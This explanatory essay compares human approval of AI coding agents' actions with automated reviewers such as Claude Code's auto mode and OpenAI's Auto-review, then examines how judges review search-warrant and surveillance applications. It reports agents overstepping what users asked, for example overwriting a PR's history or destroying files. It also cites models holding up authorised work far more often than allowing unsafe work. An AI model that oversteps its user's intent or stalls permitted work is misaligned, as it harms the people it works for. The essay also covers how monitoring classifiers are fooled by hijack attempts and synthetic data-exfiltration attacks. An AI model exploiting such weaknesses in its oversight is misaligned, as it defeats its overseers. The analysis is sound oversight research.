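Planted tests measure the catch rate directly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends them for people who approve AI agents' actions at banks and similar firms, with the test actions blocked before they can take effect. The result depends heavily on the test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people in the group with ordinary human approval let through 96 of 238 actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do, a catch rate of about 60%. That is over four times the rate in Anthropic's test. If 1% of requests were bad and there were no false refusals, these catch rates would produce approval rates of 99.4% and 99.9%, and it would take a very large number of decisions to tell them apart in practice.

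A change that a reviewer requires is good evidence of real review if it removes an actual defect, but reviewer activity alone is not. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks than on others. An auditor would therefore need to compare the request before and after the change and judge whether the original should have been approved.

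Differences between reviewers are also some evidence of real review. Some Utah judges approve nearly every application, while others in the same district approve less than 80%. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that the average judge isn't a rubber stamp, but that those who approve everything may be. The differences do show that not all judges approve everything. But judges who refused at random, at different rates, would differ in the same way, and officers may send strict judges only their best applications. A better test would be to give several judges the same set of past applications and see whether they refuse the same ones.

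Auditors can also look for mistakes among past approvals. De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and their supporting documents. Most seemed justified, but several had little or no support. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA samples from two people, without explaining what the DNA would help to prove. Most of the judges Gulati and colleagues interviewed paid no attention to what the searches they approved had found, and some thought it would be improper to judge their decisions by the results.

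An audit can estimate the catch rate if it covers refusals as well as approvals. Suppose a judge approves 950 of 1,000 applications, and auditors find that 19 of the approvals were mistakes and 30 of the 50 refusals were right. The judge therefore caught 30 of the 49 bad applications, or 61%. Utah's courts could start doing this if they kept the affidavits that judges refuse.

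## The case for asking people less often

Reviewers have limited attention, and every request uses some of it. Supporters of fewer prompts conclude that people should see only the few actions where their answer is likely to matter. A sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach, would contain most of the rest. Fixed prohibitions would rule out a few actions, and an automated reviewer would decide on the remainder.

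The companies that build agents are the main supporters of this view. Anthropic objects that approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Microsoft told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in March 2026 that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) add in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frustrated users switch the checks off or write rules that let whole families of commands through. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so many users would have no reviewer without an automated one.

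### Attention as a budget

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who tires as requests pile up. A program called a guard scores each action for risk, lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the others to the reviewer. After *l* reviews, the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is

*r*(*l*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity, meaning the number of requests they can handle before they start to tire. With *C* = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points with each further one. Reliability is 0.5 at the 50th review and reaches its floor of 0.2 at the 65th.

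A dangerous action gets through if the guard lets it run or if the reviewer approves it. Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions chosen to be hard to judge and varied the share that the guard escalated to the reviewer.

| Capacity *C* | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
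| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything let more danger through than escalating about two thirds of actions. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it in people, so the table shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way. Turan presents it as a reason to run a human study.

The benefit also depends on how well the guard separates safe actions from dangerous ones. Even the most tired reviewer in the model stops a fifth of dangerous actions, but nobody can stop an action that skips review. If the guard chose at random which actions to escalate, escalating fewer would on average let more dangerous ones through. Escalating less helps only when the actions that skip review are mostly safe, because the dangerous ones then reach the reviewer sooner, when the reviewer is less tired.

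Real reviewers might gain less from a shorter queue than simulated ones. In the simulation, moving a dangerous action from the end of a long queue to the front raises the chance of stopping it from 20% to 100%. Among Anthropic's testers, the gap between early and late prompts was only about 12 percentage points. But a guard would have many more harmless requests to remove in ordinary use, where nearly all actions are safe, than in Turan's study, where two thirds were dangerous.

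### Sandboxes and fixed prohibitions

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox. It can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands there, but it has no network access. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval, so the sandbox removed far more requests than any reviewer did.

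A sandbox works equally well whether or not anyone is paying attention. But an agent can still ruin the files inside it, and many tasks need network access or files outside it. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

A fixed prohibition refuses every matching request, so it suits only actions that are almost never right. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who forbid recursive deletes, which erase a folder and everything in it. Anthropic has also given its automated reviewer a list of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside service. The reviewer should refuse these even if the user asks for them, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

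Tighter limits block more legitimate work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested programs that decide which permissions each task needs. One program withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and another did so in 11%. An agent held to those limits could not finish these tasks without further help.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

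Auto mode is the Claude Code setting that uses an automated reviewer. Anthropic described its design in March 2026, and an action passes through it in this order:

1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or employer has written. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up a permission prompt, and a narrow "allow" rule lets the action run. Auto mode sets aside "allow" rules that are broad enough to let almost any code run.
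2. Actions that only read or search run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, because users can inspect them later with version control, which keeps a record of earlier versions.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is a separate AI model. Its quick first check answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If this check doesn't flag the action, the action runs.
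4. A slower second check reasons about each flagged action. It compares the action with more than twenty blocking rules and a short list of exceptions, and considers whether the user authorised it.
5. If the second check also finds a problem, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic left these out to prevent text from the agent or a hostile web page from influencing the classifier to approve something. Including them also made the classifier worse at catching oversteps in Anthropic's tests. But without them, the classifier lacks some relevant facts. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that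 name or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether code would go to a public destination.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented auto mode as a safer alternative to skipping permission checks and released it as a research preview for business teams. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, starting on August 14 with new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. Enterprise customers had to opt in, and their sessions still started in Manual mode in September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The default now covers terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. Users who had already chosen another mode keep it, although Claude Code may show them a one-time prompt to switch.

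### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, Auto-review, in April 2026. When Codex tries to do something outside its sandbox, such as reach a blocked website, a second agent decides whether to allow it, instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says this changes the reviewer but gives the agent no new permissions. Users turn the feature on with a setting, and Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, reports that an August release added a startup option for it.

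Unlike Claude Code's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer receives the results of earlier commands and the messages the agent has shown the user, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, as long as it changes nothing. When it refuses an action, Codex tells the agent to find a safer approach or ask the user, and not to seek the same result by a workaround. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. The user can then approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

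In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 would have prompted the user for approval. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. Like the approval rate of Claude Code's users, the reviewer's 99% approval rate does not show how many bad actions the reviewer would catch.

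### How often automated reviewers are wrong

Companies have measured this mainly with their own planted or synthetic requests. Trębacz and colleagues generated cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic tested its March design on the 52 real oversteps, 10,000 ordinary actions by employees, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders. It later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions.

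In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, scope or risk was not, and judged the 253 changes the agent tried to make. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, another Claude model labelled each change as safe or dangerous, and people checked the labels.

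| Test | Bad actions missed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real oversteps and ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured separately |
| Apollo Research, synthetic attacks after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic oversteps | 9.7% | 0.9% of actions that users had approved |
| Ji and colleagues, all changes | 81.0% | 19.8% |
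| Ji and colleagues, only changes the classifier saw | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Apollo's miss rate was 12% before Anthropic improved the classifier. Both figures combine attacks Anthropic had used for the improvements with attacks it had never seen, so the fall to 7% may overstate the improvement. On the unseen attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those previously missed and missed about 2% of those previously caught, which suggests that the improvement carried over to new attacks. However, the attacks were deliberately malicious, and an agent that misunderstands its user may be harder to catch.

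Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so the 81% figure is not an estimate for everyday use. Over a third of the changes were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Even among the changes that did reach it, the classifier blocked about 30% of the dangerous ones and 32% of the safe ones, so on these requests it distinguished between them no better than random refusal would.

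But the labels are open to dispute. Turan had a language model judge 125 actions in three roles, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly compliant reviewer, and the three reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. Anthropic has also replaced the model behind the classifier since Ji and colleagues ran their test.

Anthropic's classifier appears to have the same weakness. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the PR's history. The classifier is least reliable at judging what the user meant, which the user knows best.

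Other models are too cautious. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a study by Serdar and Mertayak in which models held up authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

An automated reviewer, like a person asked to approve `npm test`, may not be able to tell from a command's text what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool that also destroyed a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without approval. On a broader set of 682 risky tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without approval.

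These comparisons test auto mode's design better than they test the product, because the classifier ran on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's. The runs without approval also used a different agent program. Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier in Claude Code with their own system, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the project and gives an AI reviewer a report of what changed. Harm fell to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden damage and 10.0% on the broader set. Wu and colleagues had an interest in their system doing well, but the agent and the reviewing model were the same as before, so the extra information probably caused the drop. A human reviewer might benefit from such a report too.

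### Auto mode compared with ordinary users

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic called it a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, but arguably worse for people who had been reviewing every action carefully. It now argues that ordinary users don't review carefully enough to belong in the second group, and its planted test supports this.

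Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database.

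These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 12 of which involved serious harm. If the systems flagged those 12 and 178 harmless sessions under manual approval, the share would be 12 out of 190, or 6.3%. If they flagged the 12 and 488 harmless sessions in auto mode, it would be 12 out of 500, or 2.4%. These figures would match Anthropic's even though the two modes were equally safe. Differences in flagging could also hide part of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions or the share it flagged, so outsiders can't check.

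Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. Anthropic had advised against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure, so people who followed that advice would have used manual approval for work in which a mistake could damage a live database. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and these may differ from other accounts. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would provide.

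Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, since it promotes auto mode as a way to get more work done. Vorwerck writes that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic's interest is a reason to want outside tests, though the company did publish the unflattering 17% figure itself. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, found that none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's latest models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that an outside researcher succeeded in a handful of trials later that month.

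### Objections to automated reviewers

If an agent and its reviewer are language models with similar training, a request that misleads one may also mislead the other. Anthropic says the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 but can fall back to the session's own model if Sonnet 5 is unavailable. The agent and its reviewer are then the same model. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier prevents the agent from passing on its reasoning, but the classifier may still reach the same wrong conclusion on its own.

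Synthetic attacks are a poor test of this problem because they don't come from the agent's own misunderstandings. The 52 real oversteps are a better test, and the classifier missed a larger share of them than of the synthetic data leaks. But the two sets also involved different kinds of action, so shared errors may not explain the difference. Human reviewers can also share an agent's mistake, especially if they see only its explanation, but they at least know what they asked for.

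Automated review is also hard to inspect. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy, and Anthropic lets users read its blocking rules, but a model has to interpret those rules and may do so inconsistently. Approvals leave the least record. Claude Code's first check gives no reasons, so if it wrongly lets an action run, there is no explanation to examine afterwards. Trębacz and colleagues accept that Auto-review gives up the predictability of traditional security systems for flexibility, and warn that it should not count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

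When a user approves a permission prompt, an identifiable person has agreed to a particular action. Under auto mode, the user has agreed only to automated review in general, and someone who never changed the default may not have considered even that. Turan argues that people should delegate decisions to a guard only by consent, for specified kinds of action, and with the right to take them back. Users of both products can turn automated review off, but leaving a default setting on is weak evidence of consent.

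The same question arises when one person's work needs another's approval. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that its AI reviewer's approval can count towards the approvals a project requires before accepting a change. Administrators have to enable this. If they do so on a project that requires only one approval, a change could go in without a second person reading it.

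A person who approves an action without reading it can still be asked to explain the decision and has a reason to be more careful next time, whoever turns out to be legally liable, though defenders of automated review can argue that this person is responsible in name only. An engineer at the software company Gusto, quoted by Vorwerck, thinks people remain responsible when they use auto mode: "Ultimately, you’re still responsible for what happens."

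### Which decisions stay with people

If automated reviewers passed their doubtful cases to people, the people might do better than they do now. If 10 of 1,000 actions were bad, a reviewer with the error rates from Anthropic's March test would flag about eight of the bad actions and four of the good ones. Two thirds of the actions a person reviewed would then be bad, instead of 1%, and the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed far fewer cancers when cancers were common. The other two bad actions would run without anyone seeing them.

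Claude Code usually sends a blocked action back to the agent instead, and the agent often finds another route without involving the user. This saves the most attention, but users then see few of the cases where their knowledge of their own intentions would help most.

Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a company's customers or staff depend on. In Vorwerck's customer stories, the Gusto engineer checks each action by hand when working on live cloud systems, and an engineer at Nuro switches back to manual approval before Claude sends comments on a colleague's code. At the health company Garner, a manager has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. The Gusto and Nuro engineers have to recognise the risk in advance and remember to change the setting.

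## Search warrants: how fast judges approve and what they can see

Utah's electronic warrant system recorded when each judge opened an application and when the judge decided on it. De Figueiredo and colleagues used these records to study 33,465 applications that police officers submitted to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved just over 93% at first submission and 98% in the end. With withdrawals included, the figures were 90% and 97%.

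Half of all reviews took 3 minutes 3 seconds or less. The median was 2 minutes 50 seconds for approvals and 6 minutes 54 seconds for refusals, and one approval in ten took less than a minute. Refusals took longer even though a judge can refuse at the first missing element but has to find all of them before approving. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. But refusing is also more work in Utah's system, because a judge who refuses has to give a reason, while one who approves can mostly accept a warrant that the system has already filled in. Approval is therefore the easier answer, as it is for someone using an AI agent, whereas refusal was easier for the Israeli parole judges.

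### Could the judges have read the affidavits?

The median approved affidavit was 979 words long. Reading it in 2 minutes 50 seconds requires a speed of about 345 words a minute. Adults typically read nonfiction at 238 words a minute, and at that speed the affidavit would take just over four minutes, not counting time to think or prepare the warrant. Judges probably read legal documents faster than most people, especially when they see the same form every day.

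This calculation is a rough guide, because the affidavit of median length may not have had the median review time. Suppose a judge reviews a 400-word affidavit in three minutes, a 1,000-word one in ten minutes and a 3,000-word one in one minute. Dividing the median length of 1,000 words by the median time of three minutes gives 333 words a minute, but the judge's actual speeds were 133, 100 and 3,000 words a minute.

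De Figueiredo and colleagues compared each affidavit's length with the time the judge took to review it. Many approvals were too quick for the judge to have read the whole affidavit, even at 650 words a minute. They conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

A judge may not need to read every word of an affidavit. About 188 words of a general affidavit are standard text, and others describe the officer's training and experience. When the researchers used a language model to pick out the facts of each case, the median length fell to 465 words. A judge reading only those words at a leisurely 164 words a minute would finish in 2 minutes 50 seconds. Some reviews were too short even for that. The model also tended to leave out factual passages, so the essential reading was probably longer.

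Judges seem to spend more time on longer affidavits, but only about enough to skim the extra words. The correlation between length and review time was only 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo says this suggests that judges "are only doing a perfunctory reading". But a few extreme values can distort a correlation, and some approvals took up to 43 hours, presumably because the judge opened the application and then did something else. When the researchers controlled for other factors, such as the type of crime and the judge's background, every ten extra words added about a second. That is 600 words a minute, roughly the speed at which people scan a text for particular words.

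Some judges and academics who saw early results suggested that easy cases were lowering the median. Warrants to test a suspected drunk driver's blood, for example, nearly all look alike, and the judge has to hurry because the alcohol is leaving the body. De Figueiredo and colleagues checked several such explanations.

| Approved applications | Median review time |
|---|---|
| All | 2:50 |
| Drink-driving cases only | 1:58 |
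| All except drink-driving cases | 3:11 |
| First submissions only | 2:53 |
| All except those nearly identical to another application | 2:39 |

Leaving out the easy cases never raised the median by more than 21 seconds.

The researchers also looked at 1,863 applications that judges had approved in a minute or less, excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions. The affidavits were about the usual length, with a median of 1,008 words. In a random sample of forty, some were short or mostly standard text, so a quick approval was reasonable. But one judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking, although the affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of detailed facts. Another took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The warrant named neither the owner nor a place, so as written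 it allowed police to take any phone that fitted the description. The researchers think this mistake did no harm, but a judge who had read the warrant would have noticed it.

These findings don't give a catch rate, because the researchers did not have the text of refused applications and nobody has established how long a proper review takes or what share of applications should fail. Máximo Langer, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, an online journal where law professors discuss recent scholarship, accepts that there is no such baseline but still finds the researchers' concerns persuasive.

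Comparing judges with one another partly makes up for the lack of a baseline. Within the same district, some judges were 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to approve than others, and some took seven times as long. If they received similar applications, they cannot all have been applying the standard correctly. The approval rates are estimates because the records do not name the judge who refused an application. De Figueiredo and colleagues assigned each refusal to whichever judge seemed to be on call, and left out two of the eight districts because they could not work out the shifts.

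Legal experience may explain some of the differences. After controlling for other factors, the researchers found that the odds of approval were about 60% lower for judges with a law degree and about 30% lower for former prosecutors. They had expected former prosecutors to approve more. Former prosecutors may approve less because they have seen warrants fail in court and know what to look for.

### The judiciary's reply

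KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) quotes a reply from Utah's judiciary, which said its own data showed judges spending an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. Both figures can be right, because the study's three minutes is a median, although the station called it an average. If a judge reviews nine applications in three minutes each and a tenth in 93 minutes, the median is three minutes and the mean is twelve.

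Utah's data are skewed in this way. The study's mean was 22 minutes and 45 seconds, far above its median. In one case, the judge decided 126 days after opening the application, and that case alone added more than five minutes to the mean. When the researchers removed the seventeen reviews that lasted over sixty hours, the mean fell to 9 minutes and 3 seconds. The judiciary's figure of 12 minutes lies between these two means and is compatible with a median of three minutes. But a few forgotten applications can raise that figure so much that it is a poor guide to how long judges usually spend reading.

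The judiciary's complaint about the data could matter more. The judiciary said it had pointed out inaccuracies almost a year before publication and the researchers had chosen not to make its suggested corrections. KSL NewsRadio's quotations from the statement do not identify the alleged inaccuracies. De Figueiredo and colleagues discuss one possible problem. Some judges reported that the software had logged them out in the middle of a review. If the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded time would be too short. The researchers found no evidence that this happened, but they admit that their version of the data might not have revealed it. The judiciary could help settle the matter by publishing its own median review time and explaining how it measures it.

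### Have judges become less careful?

Reviews were already short in the 1980s. *The Search Warrant Process* (Van Duizend, Sutton and Carter, 1984) describes a study of seven cities by the US National Center for State Courts. Observers watched 84 warrant proceedings in only one of those cities, where the median review took 2 minutes 12 seconds and the mean took 2 minutes 48 seconds. Judges there refused seven applications, or 8%, compared with the 6% that Utah's judges refused on first submission.

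The two sets of times measure slightly different things. Officers in the older study usually appeared in person, so the time included any questions the judge asked. Utah's judges read alone on a screen, and their time included preparing the warrant. The judges in the older study may also have taken more care because someone was watching. Utah's slightly longer median therefore shows neither improvement nor a decline in review.

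Judges may not know how quickly they review warrants. The judges Van Duizend and colleagues interviewed thought the average review took three to ten minutes. De Figueiredo and colleagues report that Utah judges were shocked to hear that any review took less than sixty seconds, and they suspect that nearly all judges overestimate the time they spend.

Individual judges could still become less careful as they gain experience. In Utah, each additional year on the bench was associated with about 13 seconds less review time after controlling for other factors, or about two minutes over ten years. That is a large difference when the median is under three minutes, but it is a difference in means, which very long reviews strongly influence. Experienced judges may leave fewer applications open while they do something else. De Figueiredo and colleagues add that senior judges may be able to choose shifts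 with simpler cases. Their introduction mentions a strong correlation between tenure and approval, but their detailed results show only a small one, and only among resubmitted applications. The study therefore provides some evidence that long-serving judges decide faster, but little that they approve more applications.

Growing workloads might also have made reviews shorter. Utah's officers submitted about 27 applications a day in 2017, 37 in 2019 and 42 in January 2020, the last month in the data. De Figueiredo and colleagues do not report median review times for each year, so their results do not show whether judges sped up, but the timestamps could be used to check.

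The number of warrants alone does not explain three-minute reviews. The busiest district, which includes Salt Lake City, received only about 15 applications a day, which would take 45 minutes at three minutes each. But usually only one judge is on call, and that judge also handles arrest warrants, protective orders, first court appearances and bail decisions. Some requests also arrive late at night. One judge told Van Duizend and colleagues about sometimes being too sleepy when reviewing applications at night to remember much of them in the morning. Another admitted approving at least one warrant at night and deciding the next morning that it was a mistake.

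### What the judge cannot see

A judge who reads every word of a warrant application still sees only what the officer has written. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, broke down the door of Breonna Taylor's home during a drug investigation centred on her former boyfriend. Her current boyfriend, Kenneth Walker, mistook them for intruders and fired a shot, and officers shot and killed her. The judge who approved the search had signed five warrants in twelve minutes, all allowing police to enter without knocking.

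Police need a particular reason to enter without knocking, such as a danger to officers or a risk that someone will destroy evidence. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite legal commentators who found little or nothing in the affidavit to suggest that Taylor or Walker posed either risk. A careful judge could have noticed that. But the affidavit also falsely said that a detective had confirmed with a postal inspector that Taylor's former boyfriend was receiving packages at her home. The judge could not have discovered this lie by reading more slowly. Another detective later pleaded guilty to conspiring to falsify the affidavit. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Walker's actions, not the warrant, were the legal cause of Taylor's death, but that ruling does not make the approval any sounder.

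In an ordinary court case, the other side could have challenged the claim about the packages. Warrant review has to be one-sided, because a suspect who knew about the search could hide the evidence. The main safeguard against false statements is therefore the officer's oath. Van Duizend and colleagues found that officers and judges treated the oath as a formality. When one judge asked about a contradiction between an officer's spoken account and the affidavit, the officer replied, "I didn't write that," despite having signed it.

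The oath is weaker still when the officer relies on someone else's information. A confidential informant was the main source for 37% of applications in the average city and for 75% of those in drug cases. The judge does not know who the informant is, and the informant takes no oath. About three in ten applications that relied on informants included no other evidence to support the tip. Officers often vouched for informants in paragraphs that hardly changed from one affidavit to the next. In 1982 the head of a sheriff's narcotics bureau in Louisiana was arrested for perjury after swearing to a tip from an informant who, according to the district attorney, did not exist.

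Judges can ask questions, and some judges in the study let officers add missing information on the spot. But Van Duizend and colleagues observed that judges often asked about things the affidavit already stated. Such questions do not test whether the officer is telling the truth, and they suggest that the judge had not read the affidavit closely.

Judges also deal with the same officers repeatedly. An officer's history of reliable applications is useful when the judge cannot check the facts, but it may make a dishonest application from a trusted officer harder to catch. A judge may also hesitate to refuse an officer they will soon see again. One new magistrate in the older seven-city study recalled a colleague's greeting, "Welcome to law enforcement." De Figueiredo and colleagues quote a 1970s survey in which some judges in Virginia reasoned that the police knew the facts best, so a magistrate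 should generally issue the warrant.

Officers can make this worse by choosing which judge to ask, a practice known as judge shopping. In one of the seven cities, a single judge signed 53% of the sampled warrants and remembered refusing only one application in a long career. Van Duizend and colleagues heard that this was because the judge lived near a motorway exit, which was convenient at night. In another city, officers systematically avoided a judge with a reputation for being demanding. They usually said they wanted to avoid "the hassle", not to get bad warrants approved, but a preference for quick approvals also steers weak applications towards lenient judges.

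Utah's rota of on-call judges limits officers' choice of judge but does not remove it. De Figueiredo and colleagues heard from officers who waited for a shift to change, and found strong signs in the data that officers time their applications around shift changes.

A prosecutor's review before the application reaches the judge can catch some problems. In the older study, prosecutors rejected few applications outright, but they asked officers to add information to between 10% and 50% of applications, depending on the city. Adding reviewers can also make each reviewer less careful. Van Duizend and colleagues found people at several stages who assumed that an earlier reviewer would have stopped a bad warrant or that a later one would catch it.

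### Why later courts seldom correct a bad approval

A defendant can ask a court to exclude the evidence from a search by arguing that the warrant was invalid. *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, lets defendants challenge the truth of an affidavit, but they have to clear several hurdles:

1. Before the court will hold a hearing, the defendant has to make a substantial preliminary showing that the affidavit contains a false statement.
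2. The officer must have made the statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. An honest or merely careless mistake is not enough.
3. The court sets the false statement aside and asks whether the rest of the affidavit still shows probable cause. If it does, the warrant stands.

A defendant often lacks the information needed to meet the first requirement. Someone who suspects that an officer invented an informant, for example, may need to know who the informant was supposed to be. In the seven cities they studied, Van Duizend and colleagues found only eleven requests to reveal an informant's identity, four of which succeeded.

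If an honest officer relied on a warrant that the judge approved on too little evidence, the good-faith rule in *United States v. Leon* usually keeps what the search found admissible. The rule has an exception for judges who abandon their judicial role and act as a rubber stamp for the police. Defendants will find this hard to prove about a particular approval, because most courts don't record how long the judge spent on it. Even where such records exist, de Figueiredo and colleagues expect a defendant to succeed only by showing that probable cause was missing. Another exception applies when the affidavit was so weak that no reasonable officer would have relied on the warrant. In practice, these exceptions leave out borderline mistakes, which are also the ones a hurried judge is most likely to miss.

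Both decisions help only people the state prosecutes. In six of the seven cities, Van Duizend and colleagues found a resulting criminal case for only 25% to 48% of the warrants that police carried out, partly because records were incomplete. If police search someone's home but bring no charges, that person has no evidence to exclude. That person can sue for damages, but such suits are rare, and judges are immune from them.

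Defendants asked the court to exclude evidence in 139 of the 347 cases the researchers traced, and succeeded in 17. Twelve of those 17 still ended in conviction. The low success rate may partly mean that the warrants were sound, as one public defender told the researchers. Police also seized something in at least 84% of the searches they reported back to the court, though they probably often filed no report when they found nothing. But courts presume that a warrant is valid, and a prosecutor said that defence lawyers "roll over" when they see one. A judge's approval therefore makes a search harder to challenge later, even if the judge barely read the application.

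The judge at trial is usually not the one who approved the warrant, and de Figueiredo and colleagues think the approving judge is unlikely to find out if a court later excludes the evidence. If they don't get that feedback, judges can become faster with experience but no better at recognising bad applications.

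## The US surveillance court: changes, refusals and missing facts

A judge on the surveillance court has more help than a judge on call in Utah, because staff lawyers have already questioned the government and looked for weaknesses in the application. Two official counts of the court's decisions give opposite impressions.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), the government filed 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2025. Of these, 250 included requests for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and changed the proposed order in eight. The department's report also gives figures from the courts' administrative office, which cover 257 proposed applications. The court granted 157 of them as proposed, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three in full, so it changed or refused 39%.

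### The draft stage

The government first sends a draft, which Walton described as nearly final but without the officials' signatures that the law requires. The court's lawyers talk to the government's lawyers every day, mostly by secure telephone, and may ask, for example, why the government believes a suspect uses a particular phone. If the judge still has a concern, the government can ask for a hearing, where the judge can question the Justice Department lawyer and a witness from the intelligence agency.

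The Justice Department counts only final applications, so it leaves out drafts that the government drops. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a dropped draft as a refusal if the government dropped it after learning that the court would not grant it. The two totals for 2025 differ by three, which is also the number of full refusals, so the government probably never filed final versions of those three. Most of the modifications must also have come at the draft stage, since the court changed so few orders after filing.

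The Administrative Office counts a modification when the court makes a substantive change to the government's proposed order. The court might shorten the surveillance, demand extra reports, change the description of the target, or tighten the rules on keeping and sharing information about Americans. In a partial refusal, the court allows some targets, places or methods but not others. Neither category includes cases where the government only adds facts to its application because the judge wanted more evidence.

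The 39% therefore doesn't measure the share of flawed applications that judges caught, because it leaves out weak applications that the government repaired with new facts and includes sound ones for which the judge only wanted an extra report. The drafts are secret, so outsiders can't compare them with the final versions. The government might also ask for more than it needs if it expects judges to trim its requests.

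The number of changes also casts some doubt on Clarke's argument that experienced government lawyers know what the judges want. If they knew exactly, they would not need to change more than a third of their drafts, although sending a draft may simply be the easiest way to find out. When Walton's letters appeared, the public radio station KRWG noted that the court's staff sometimes met government lawyers two or three times a week, which could mean close scrutiny or a close relationship.

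### Did scrutiny rise or become visible?

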